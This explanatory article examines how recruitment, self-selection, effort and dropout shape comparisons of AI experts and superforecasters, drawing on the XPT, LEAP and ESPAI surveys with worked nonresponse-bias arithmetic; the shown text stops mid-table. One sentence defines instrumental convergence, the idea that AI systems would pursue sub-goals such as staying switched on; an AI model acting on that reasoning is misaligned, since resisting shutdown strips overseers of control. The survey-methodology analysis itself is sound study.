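# Who takes part in AI forecasting comparisons, and how recruitment, pay, effort and dropout affect the results

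## How can the choice of participants change the result of a forecasting comparison?

In an AI forecasting comparison, two or more groups of people predict the same facts about artificial intelligence, such as a benchmark score or the date of a milestone, and researchers later check whose predictions were closer. The two most important groups in this literature are domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are people the organisers class as having specialist knowledge of the question's field, here usually AI. Superforecasters were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. Everyone in both groups is a volunteer. Organisers recruit them through different channels and ask for hours of their time, and some drop out, so a difference between the groups' scores can reflect who took part as well as who forecasts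 better.

Three projects come up throughout. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast and argued about threats to humanity, including AI. FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and first reported on it that November. LEAP regularly collects AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, polls only researchers who have published at leading AI venues, so it has no second group to compare with the experts.

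Governments routinely consult experts on new technologies, so it matters whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as an attempt to give policymakers better evidence than anecdote. But subject knowledge does not guarantee forecasting skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) concedes that the 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The two groups' forecasts can also differ widely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), FRI's research director put the XPT experts' average probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters' at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential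 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical overall accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering within their own field. On four measures of AI progress, however, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. This gap provides weaker support than it appears to for the view that AI experts are better at forecasting AI, largely because of how people came to be in the two groups.

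### What an accuracy gap measures

Most of this research scores forecasts with some version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The XPT's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and its domain experts had given it 8.6%. A forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and a forecast of 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both scores are poor, since a forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25, but the second is better by 0.12.

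Had no AI system reached gold, the same two people would have scored 0.0005 and 0.0074, and the first would have led by about 0.007. It would therefore take roughly seventeen uneventful questions of this kind to offset one surprise. An accuracy gap, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores on resolved questions, can thus depend on a few events to which one group happened to give a higher probability.

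Papers define the Brier score differently. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) doubles the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so its scale runs from 0 to 2; all Brier scores here use the scale from 0 to 1. The paper also describes a standardised version, which subtracts the average score forecasters earned on a question and divides by the spread of those scores. Without some such adjustment, a person who answered only the easy questions would look skilled.

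### Four steps from the invitation to the final score

Suppose a machine-learning professor and a superforecaster would forecast AI equally well given the same time and motivation. Each person's score enters the comparison only if they are invited, agree to take part, work on the questions and stay to the end.

A sampling frame is the defined list of people from whom a study draws its participants. ESPAI's 2023 frame consisted of researchers who had published at one of six AI venues in the prior year, which excluded, for example, a professor who had spent that year writing a textbook instead of papers. A study without such a list has a convenience sample, made up of people who were reachable and willing. Convenience samples can contain excellent forecasters, but nobody can tell how many people passed up the chance to join or what those people think. A survey with a good frame can still go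 wrong, as Murphy and colleagues point out, because the frame misses part of the population of interest or because the people who respond differ systematically from those who do not.

People invited to forecast decide for themselves whether to take part, and their reasons may be linked to their forecasts. This is called self-selection. A professor may decline because she has a grant deadline or thinks that probabilities for distant events are silly, or she may accept because she is worried about AI and wants her worry on record. The deadline probably doesn't bias the results, because it has little to do with what she would have predicted. The other two reasons produce nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't on the thing being measured.

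Groups that take part in the same comparison may differ in how much time and care they give their forecasts, or in how often they update them. This difference is called an effort asymmetry, and some studies leave more room for it than others. ESPAI asked each respondent about the timing of only four of its 39 tasks, while the XPT posed 172 questions and ran for months. Atanasov and Himmelstein list signs of effort on a forecasting platform, including the number of forecasts, the time spent and the frequency of updates, and note a general expectation that more active forecasters will do better. If a professor enters the first number that occurs to her while an equally able superforecaster looks up the trend, their scores will differ.

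The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of a report on social surveys, treats attrition, or participants dropping out, as a form of nonresponse. If people drop out after the first round, researchers can still compare the answers they gave with those of the people who stayed. Differential attrition means dropout at different rates, or for different reasons, in the groups compared. Two groups can each lose a fifth of their members and still become less comparable if one loses its bored members and the other its busy ones.

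Modest differences in who is invited, who accepts and who finishes can multiply into a large difference in who appears in the final data. If experts who expect fast AI progress are 1.5 times as likely as other experts to be invited, 1.5 times as likely to accept once invited, and 1.5 times as likely to finish once they accept, they are about 3.4 times as likely to appear in the final data.

Superforecasters have already been through most of these selection steps. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that coined the label, selected the top 2% of forecasters after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Anyone who did well on that test had already volunteered, worked and stayed. Experts can be identified from their résumés, which don't show whether they enjoy forecasting or will put up with months of it. Because of this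 difference, the remaining steps in a new comparison probably filter the two groups differently.

### When nonresponse biases an average

Statisticians have a compact expression for the damage. Give each person in the frame a chance of responding, ρ, and an answer, y, which the person would give if asked. Then

bias of the respondents' average ≈ Cov(ρ, y) / ρ̄

where Cov(ρ, y) is the covariance between the chance of responding and the answer, and ρ̄ is the average response rate. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the expression to the statistician Bethlehem. It follows from the fact that each person counts in the respondents' average in proportion to ρ. That average is therefore roughly the mean of ρy divided by the mean of ρ. The mean of ρy equals the mean of ρ times the mean of y, plus the covariance; divide through by ρ̄ and what remains is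 the true mean plus the bias.

Suppose a study invites 1,000 AI experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI. Half are risk-concerned (they give a high probability), and each would say 20%. The other half are sceptical (they give a low one), and each would say 4%, so the true average is 12%. If 30% of the risk-concerned experts respond but only 10% of the sceptical ones do, the study gets 150 answers of 20% and 50 answers of 4%. Their average is 16%, which is four percentage points too high. The formula gives the same error. Each group's response chance is 0.1 from the mean of 0.2, and its answer is 8 points from the mean of 12%, so the covariance is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Dividing that by the mean response chance gives 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

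Other response rates applied to the same 1,000 people give these results:

| Risk-concerned who respond | Sceptical who respond | Overall response rate | Respondents' average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 16% | +4 points |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 12% | none |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 14.3% | +2.3 points |
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 16% | +4 points |

Nonresponse biases a survey's average when the people who answer think differently from the people who don't. A survey with a 5% response rate can therefore get the right average while one with a 70% response rate gets it wrong. A low response rate allows a larger bias but does not create one by itself. It does make the average noisier, since a 5% response rate among 1,000 people yields only 50 answers.

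Evidence from ordinary surveys suggests that a low response rate does not necessarily bias the results. The National Research Council cites Groves and Peytcheva's compilation of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also describes a Pew Research Center experiment that compared Pew's usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, with a slower one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in the other seven.

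The same chapter describes a more worrying case. People who volunteer are more likely than others to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how common volunteering is. The difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by age, sex and so on does not correct the error. Joining a months-long forecasting project is much more like volunteering than like answering a five-day poll. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that the traits to worry about are attitudes, which lists of authors don't record.

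The bias of a given forecasting study is hard to determine. It depends on the covariance, which Flygare and Hedlin note is hard to estimate because the nonrespondents' answers are missing.

In a comparison of accuracy, y is a person's Brier score instead of a probability. The error in the measured gap between experts and superforecasters is then the experts' bias minus the superforecasters' bias. If busy, able people stay away from both groups to the same extent, the two biases cancel and the gap is unaffected. The gap is distorted when selection affects the two groups differently.

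Selection can also affect scores through participants' beliefs. Suppose experts who expect fast AI progress are more likely than their colleagues to join a study, and progress then turns out to be fast. The participating experts will score better than experts at large, even if they are no more skilled at forecasting. If progress had stalled, the same selection would have made them score worse. The XPT's AI questions resolved on the fast side, so this kind of selection would have raised its experts' scores, but whether it occurred is a separate empirical question.

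### Claims about participants and claims about populations

"Experts were more accurate than superforecasters" can mean that the particular experts in a study submitted forecasts that scored better than those of the particular superforecasters, or that AI experts in general are more accurate than superforecasters in general. Readers easily confuse the two claims, and headlines make this more likely.

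Participation problems mostly weaken claims about wider populations. On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants finished 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that the Forecasting Research Institute reports as not statistically significant. That result holds for those participants and questions, however the participants were recruited. But a claim about AI experts in general requires defining who counts as one and arguing that those who took part resemble those who did not. Murphy and colleagues call "representative" a contested term and use it narrowly, to mean that their weighted experts match the observable characteristics of the sampling frame, a list intended to track the people whom policymakers would consult. Their claim does not cover experts outside that frame.

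Significance tests do not correct the error described by the formula above. They account for chance variation on the assumption that participants resemble a random sample, whereas this error stays the same size however many people take part. A finding of parity is no safer than a finding of difference, because who takes part can hide a real gap as easily as it can create a false one.

A minister deciding what kind of adviser to appoint needs the claim about populations, but the claim about participants is enough for someone deciding how much weight to give LEAP's next round of forecasts, since many of the same people will be forecasting again.

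Even a claim limited to the people who took part can mislead if the groups differ in effort or some participants drop out. If one group worked twice as long, its better score shows that its forecasts were more accurate, but is a poor measure of ability. Dropout can change which participants the result describes. Suppose that five of ten experts would average a Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better, and the other five 0.30, giving a group average of 0.20. If the weaker five leave before the end and the organisers score only those who finish, the average becomes 0.10, although no one's forecasting has improved.

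## Who ends up being counted as an AI expert or a superforecaster?

In the XPT, AI experts were people who heard about the tournament, applied, and had backgrounds that FRI's analysts judged sufficient. Superforecasters qualified instead by outscoring other volunteers in an earlier forecasting tournament.

### How the XPT recruited its experts

According to FRI's report on the tournament, the organisers contacted organisations working on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), university departments, and research labs at universities and companies to find participants. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the team also asked its professional contacts to forward the invitation to experts they knew.

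One advertisement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe a leading concern. The advertisement asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified.

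A call like this reaches some AI experts much more easily than others. A machine-learning researcher who has never thought much about extinction is unlikely to read the forum. Even if a friend sends her the link, she may reasonably conclude that the organisers want someone else.

Karger says about 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publication record and work history, and where they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. FRI offered places to the applicants with the most expertise and ended up with 80 experts, roughly one for every six applicants. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and didn't apply. Even if screening kept out weak applicants, it could not add strong researchers who had never applied.

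The group of 80 consisted of 32 AI experts, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity. AI had the largest share because the team wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly match the number of questions about it.

FRI treated people as domain experts only on questions in their own field, so a climate scientist was a non-domain expert on a question about AI. Any XPT result for AI experts is therefore based on at most 32 people, and often fewer, because participants could skip many questions. Everyone had to forecast human extinction from AI, and FRI's report lists 27 AI experts and 88 superforecasters for that question. Only two AI experts answered an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment, compared with 33 superforecasters.

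### What the experts' backgrounds reveal about their views

FRI asked participants about their ties to the existential-risk community. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. Two hundred hours is five full working weeks, so the second group consists of people with a job or a serious commitment in the area, while the first includes anyone who had attended a single meetup.

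The share of AI researchers at large who have gone to a meetup is almost certainly far below 42%. But these figures cover what people had done, not what they believed. Someone might go to a meetup because she is already worried about AI, or to argue with people who are. The figures also pool all 80 experts, so the share among the 32 AI specialists could be higher or lower.

This mix of people would affect the median most if every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher probability of AI catastrophe than every expert who had not. The non-attendees would then fill the bottom 58% of the ranking, and the median of the whole group would be at their 86th percentile (50/58 = 0.86). For the superforecasters, the same assumption would put the group's median at the 55th percentile of non-attendees (50/91 = 0.55), barely above the 50th. The real effect must be smaller, because the views of attendees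 and non-attendees surely overlap.

In the XPT, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. The experts' ties to effective altruism could account for some of this difference. Estimating how much would require comparing the forecasts of attendees and non-attendees, which the attendance figures alone don't allow.

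FRI's team said it expected the XPT's biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than, for example, attendees of a global health security conference, because several recruitment channels had links to effective altruism or existential-risk work. The same channels supplied the AI experts.

None of this makes the experts worse forecasters. A person who spends five weeks a year on AI risk may well follow AI progress more closely than a researcher focused on one narrow technical problem, and so may predict benchmark scores better. But that person's success would be poor evidence of how well the researcher would forecast.

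### Disputes over who was an expert

Some participants doubted that the experts knew much about AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of that group, published an account that Alexander quotes. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody "with substantial expertise in machine learning". He thought the experts knew more about their fields than news pundits or politicians did, but perhaps not much more.

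FRI's report, by contrast, describes an expert group that included well-published AI researchers from top-ranked academic and industrial labs, graduate students in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

Both accounts can be true. The tournament kept participants in separate groups, and McCluskey acknowledged that he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If a third of the AI experts, say 11 people, knew machine learning in depth, and he dealt with 20 of the other 168 participants, picked at random, he would have had about a one-in-four chance of meeting none of the 11. His report is weak evidence that such people were absent, but better evidence that they were not widespread. FRI keeps participants' institutions and roles confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question by looking up CVs.

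In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament, possibly including the "AI experts", if these were people who built robot arms. Of the 32 AI experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in a single year, which counts against his suspicion about the group as a whole, though it could still be true of some of them.

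Among the critics, McCluskey looked for knowledge of machine learning and Alexander for familiarity with the debate about AI risk, and someone can have either without the other. Which matters more depends on the question. A machine-learning researcher has an obvious advantage in predicting a benchmark score, but it is much less clear that she has one in predicting whether humanity survives until 2100. The XPT's label covered both kinds of knowledge, so an average over all 32 AI experts hides any difference between the two kinds of expert. LEAP, which began three years later, sorts its experts into defined categories.

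Karger largely accepts the criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that there is no good definition of an expert and that the XPT's recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc". He also said that the experts had closer ties to effective altruism, and were perhaps younger, than the people usually thought of as experts. He would have liked to start with a defined list of 2,000 people, sample from it, and explain how the sample related to a larger population. He still thought there were good reasons to collect forecasts from the people FRI recruited, which is fair as long as readers don't treat those people as a cross-section of the field.

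The superforecasters' credentials also drew complaints. One anonymous participant believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster but said they were not one. This claim is unverified, and the participant could easily have misunderstood how FRI classified them. A few such errors would also have little effect on the group's average. If five of the 89 superforecasters had no forecasting track record and scored one standard deviation worse than the rest, the average would move by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

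### How volunteers become superforecasters

The label "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence community in the first half of the 2010s. Thousands of people volunteered to forecast for the project. Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that it picked its top 2% using a single measure, a forecaster's performance rank at the end of the season. The rank depended on Brier scores for people who stated probabilities, and on earnings for people who traded in prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens.

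In a season with 2,000 forecasters, this rule would count the top 40 as superforecasters. Their rank shows that they beat the other 1,960 volunteers on that season's questions, which were mostly about geopolitics and economics. They could rank quite differently among machine-learning researchers on questions about machine learning.

Superforecasters had to volunteer a second time to enter the XPT, so those who had lost interest in forecasting or did not want to spend months thinking about human extinction could decline. About one in nine of the superforecasters who took part had already spent more than 200 hours on existential-risk work in the past year. The subject may therefore have attracted some of them, but there is no comparable figure for those who stayed away.

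### Regression to the mean

Forecasters who score highest in one season tend to do less well in the next, even if nobody's ability changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A season's score reflects both skill and luck, so the top scorers tend to be people who were lucky as well as skilled, and the luck does not carry over to the next set of questions.

The size of the fall depends on how closely scores in one season track scores in the next. If scores follow a bell curve in both seasons, then

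expected standing next season = r × standing this season

where r is the correlation between the two seasons' scores, and standing is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The top 2% of a bell curve sit 2.42 standard deviations above the average. Their expected lead in the following season, for several possible correlations, is:

| Correlation between seasons (r) | Expected lead next season, in standard deviations | Percentile at that level |
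|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.42 | 99th |
| 0.8 | 1.94 | 97th |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 89th |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 73rd |
| 0 | 0 | 50th |

The correlation would be 1 if the ranking reflected only skill and 0 if it reflected only luck. Asking more questions raises the correlation because good and bad luck are more likely to cancel out. A selection rule therefore needs something like 100 questions, since a high rank after only ten would be weak evidence of skill.

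The Good Judgment Project's rankings reflected more than luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that superforecasters outperformed the project's own prediction market by about 25 or 30 percent. The project could identify superforecasters only after a season of forecasting, so this lead presumably comes from new questions that weren't used to select them.

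However, some of the superforecasters' lead may have come from working in teams with one another, as the project arranged. AI Impacts reports that ordinary forecasters in teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. A superforecaster who enters a new study without those teammates may therefore have a smaller advantage than 25 or 30%.

A superforecaster's advantage probably shrinks further when the questions change from geopolitics to AI. Scores on geopolitical questions probably correlate less with scores on AI questions than with scores from another season of geopolitical questions, since knowing how often ceasefires collapse doesn't help predict AI benchmark scores.

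Regression to the mean does not bias the new comparison. The AI questions were not used to choose the superforecasters, so their scores on those questions fairly measure how they did. Their old lead may not have lasted, however, and a smaller lead would not prove that they had got worse.

### Did the superforecasters' advantage carry over to AI?

The XPT's early results suggest that superforecasters' past accuracy did not carry over to AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with outcomes on three tests of language models. On MATH (competition mathematics), domain experts had given the result that occurred a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU (knowledge across many academic subjects), and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY (understanding long passages).

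Superforecasters came closer than domain experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

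In both AI and green technology, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate for AI, which moved quickly, and more accurate for green technology, which moved slowly. A general habit of predicting slow change could produce both results, even if the two groups understood both fields equally well. There are too few outcomes to distinguish such a habit from real insight, but the pattern is a reason not to judge the superforecasters' skill from the AI results alone.

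The two groups also had much in common. The educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, about ten times the spread between the tournament's best and worst groups. Yet individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Part of the reason is that many of the questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and on such questions even a large advantage in skill has little effect on scores.

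### Credentials against a track record

FRI chose its experts for their credentials, which predict forecasting skill much less well than past accuracy does. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify skilled forecasters and grouped them into five categories, listed roughly by how strongly they relate to skill, with past accuracy first and expertise last. The expertise measures include publications, field of study and professional activities, which is close to what FRI's analysts looked at when screening applicants.

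FRI could hardly have selected AI experts by accuracy, because few have answered enough forecasting questions. The ordering reflects research that drew heavily on geopolitical tournaments, where anyone who reads the news can form a sensible view. Technical knowledge may matter more in forecasting AI.

Still, the selection should have given the superforecasters an advantage. If they had kept a lead of about 1.2 standard deviations, half of the one that earned them the label, and the AI experts forecast no better than the ordinary volunteers the superforecasters had once beaten, the superforecasters should have won easily on questions where specialist knowledge was useless. But the XPT's groups finished within 0.18 standard deviations of one another, though the comparison is rough because the two standard deviations describe different sets of people. The experts' knowledge may have made up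 the difference, in which case it improved their forecasts a great deal. Or the gap may have been small to begin with, because the superforecasters' lead had mostly faded or because experts who volunteer for months of forecasting are unusually good at it.

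## Are people who worry about AI risk more likely to take part than sceptics?

If worried researchers accept invitations because AI risk matters to them, and sceptics decline because they find the subject silly, a study's participants will be more worried on average than the field. But some sceptics might take part to rebut the worriers, which would pull the average the other way. Many busy researchers delete every survey they get, whatever they think about AI.

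All of these things surely happen to some extent. Their net effect is the ratio of a risk-concerned researcher's chance of taking part to a sceptical researcher's chance.

ESPAI offers the best evidence on this ratio because AI Impacts knows exactly whom it invited.

### Whom ESPAI invited and who answered

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained. The team received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey, which went to authors from only two of the conferences, had a response rate of 17%.

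These rates are ordinary for a big expert survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and which implied a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But 85% of the researchers they reached did not answer. Among those who did, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The share among all the researchers reached would be 6% if none of those who did not answer held that view, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence about why people answered.

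The survey's best-known result is that the median respondent put the chance of such outcomes at 5%. Of all respondents, 58% gave 5% or more. If selection inflated that share by more than eight percentage points, the true median is below 5%.

### How the invitations hid the topic

The team tried to prevent people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The emails described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50, which a trial had shown to raise the response rate, and the team sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. People who respond because of the payment or reminders are less likely to be motivated by strong views about AI.

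Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered AI risk, because the emails named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, which had received a lot of press. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that few people would have learned much this way. One link went to the 2016 paper's abstract, which covers only the timing of AI progress, and another went to a page of 2022 results that doesn't mention extinction until well down the page.

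In 2022, Grace also tried sending the invitation under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8 or 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email and pursuing whatever seemed to work. A logo could also change the survey's answers without changing its response rate, for example by attracting ten worried researchers and putting off ten sceptics.

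Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If they had all stayed and given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of respondents giving 5% or more would have dropped from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. It is very unlikely that they would all have answered this way, because many must have left before the third page, and people close surveys for many reasons.

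About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts infers that few sceptics stayed away because of the extinction questions, since anyone who would refuse a survey over them would presumably also quit on reaching them. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a sceptic who is ten minutes into the survey and expects to be paid $50 has a reason to finish that they did not have when the email arrived.

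### Comparing respondents with people who did not answer

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

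According to the paper's abstract, most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the gaps in these numbers. Still, most of the traits did not predict people's answers, so the gaps matter less than they otherwise would. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

The clearest difference in opinion was between respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia and those who took it elsewhere. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) about 11 years earlier, and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or a similar disaster. If 40% of the researchers invited were in Asia, then about 34% of the respondents were, and the shortfall would make the survey's average forecast about eight months too late. Eight months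 is only a rough estimate, because it treats people who live in Asia and people who studied there as the same group. But the bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics of the survey fear, since the missing researchers expect AI sooner and see it as riskier.

None of these checks can rule out that researchers' opinions about AI risk affected whether they responded. Suppose that in both universities and industry, half the researchers are concerned about risk and half are sceptical, and that 22.5% of the concerned researchers respond but only 7.5% of the sceptical ones do. Universities and industry then both have a response rate of 15%, so comparing them would not reveal the bias. Yet three quarters of the respondents are concerned about risk, compared with half of the field. Weighting the answers by workplace would not help, since the weights would all be equal.

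Most of the traits did not predict opinions, so missing industry researchers probably did little harm to the results. For the same reason, where people work is a poor guide to what they believe about AI risk.

Respondents' past interest in the subject is a closer measure of their opinions. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% said so about when such machines would arrive. People who work on AI safety would almost certainly choose that answer, so they made up at most about a tenth of the sample. Among respondents who had thought about the social impacts "a little" or "very little", Grace found that the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%.

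This is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the headline number, but weaker evidence against milder selection bias. A researcher who is vaguely uneasy about AI and one who is vaguely contemptuous of the debate might both say they have thought about the issue "a little", and the uneasy one might still be more likely to answer.

### What the critics say

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with three researchers who were invited to take the survey, and their reasons illustrate most of the rival explanations. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected that some required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning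 researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She said she generally does not reply when strangers email her asking for more work.

One critic of the questions did not take part, another was counted, and a busy researcher never considered the matter. These cases show that sceptics don't all behave alike, but three people are too few to show which reaction is most common.

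Mitchell also guessed that the survey would attract more junior people, because they get less email or are keener to be heard. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers suggests she was right. But this skew probably made little difference to the results on risk, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

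She also objected that the sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well care more about discrimination than about extinction. But people tend to become AI researchers because they find AI promising, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

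In online discussion of the survey results, one critic argued that a 15% response rate is far too low for a subject this loaded, and pointed out that some medical journals ask for at least 60%. The critic had also spoken to computer science professors, one of whom said the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. Grace replied that the invitation had not been specific about the subject, and asked why the critic's impression of the field should be less biased than the survey. Her second point is fair, because a professor's friends and colleagues are also a convenience sample, and nobody has checked how they differ from everyone else.

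Sceptics do answer some surveys about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about. Scepticism was this common even though recruitment deliberately included people from an AI safety fellowship.

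Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the ideas used in AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Researchers who have never come across this vocabulary might find a survey about it tedious and give up, even if they aren't hostile to the subject. But Field's data cover only people who answered, so they don't show whether familiarity or concern affects the decision to respond.

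### How strong would the selection have to be?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied to the online critic by asking for a number. Suppose 40% of the respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something as bad, and researchers with that view were three times as likely to answer as everyone else.

Out of every 100 respondents, 40 hold the view and 60 do not. Since holders were three times as likely to answer, each of them stands for only a third as many researchers. The 40 holders therefore count as 13.3, and the true share is 13.3 / (13.3 + 60), or about 18%. In general,

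true share = p / (p + k(1 − p))

where p is the share among respondents and k is how many times as likely holders are to respond. For p = 40%, the formula gives:

| k | True share |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (holders less likely to answer) | 50% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 18% |

Christiano thought a ratio of 3 was implausibly large for a survey whose invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest ratios between demographic groups were around 1.5, and he expected any effect of opinion to be about that size or smaller. On that view, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. He also pointed out that even a fall from 40% to 20% would be no worse than other sources of error in the survey, such as question wording.

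The demographic figures are a reasonable starting point, but they are weak evidence of how strongly opinion affects whether people respond. Belief about AI risk could have a larger effect than a person's employer does, because it is closer to the survey's subject. The vague invitation should make the effect smaller, but nobody has measured which of these matters more.

The 5% median is more sensitive to the ratio than the share in Christiano's example is. With 58% of respondents at 5% or above, a ratio of only 1.4 would mean the true share was half, and it is hard to be confident that the ratio was lower than that. A median a little under 5% would not matter much, though, and even at a ratio of 3, about one researcher in six would give a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction.

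### A survey in which 3% named existential risk

The results of a University College London (UCL) survey seem very different. In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of 3,718 written answers, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

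The team had built its list from the authors of AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over about four years, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both are right, because the higher figure counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. Counting both surveys in the same way gives:

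| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 17.7% | 7.6% |
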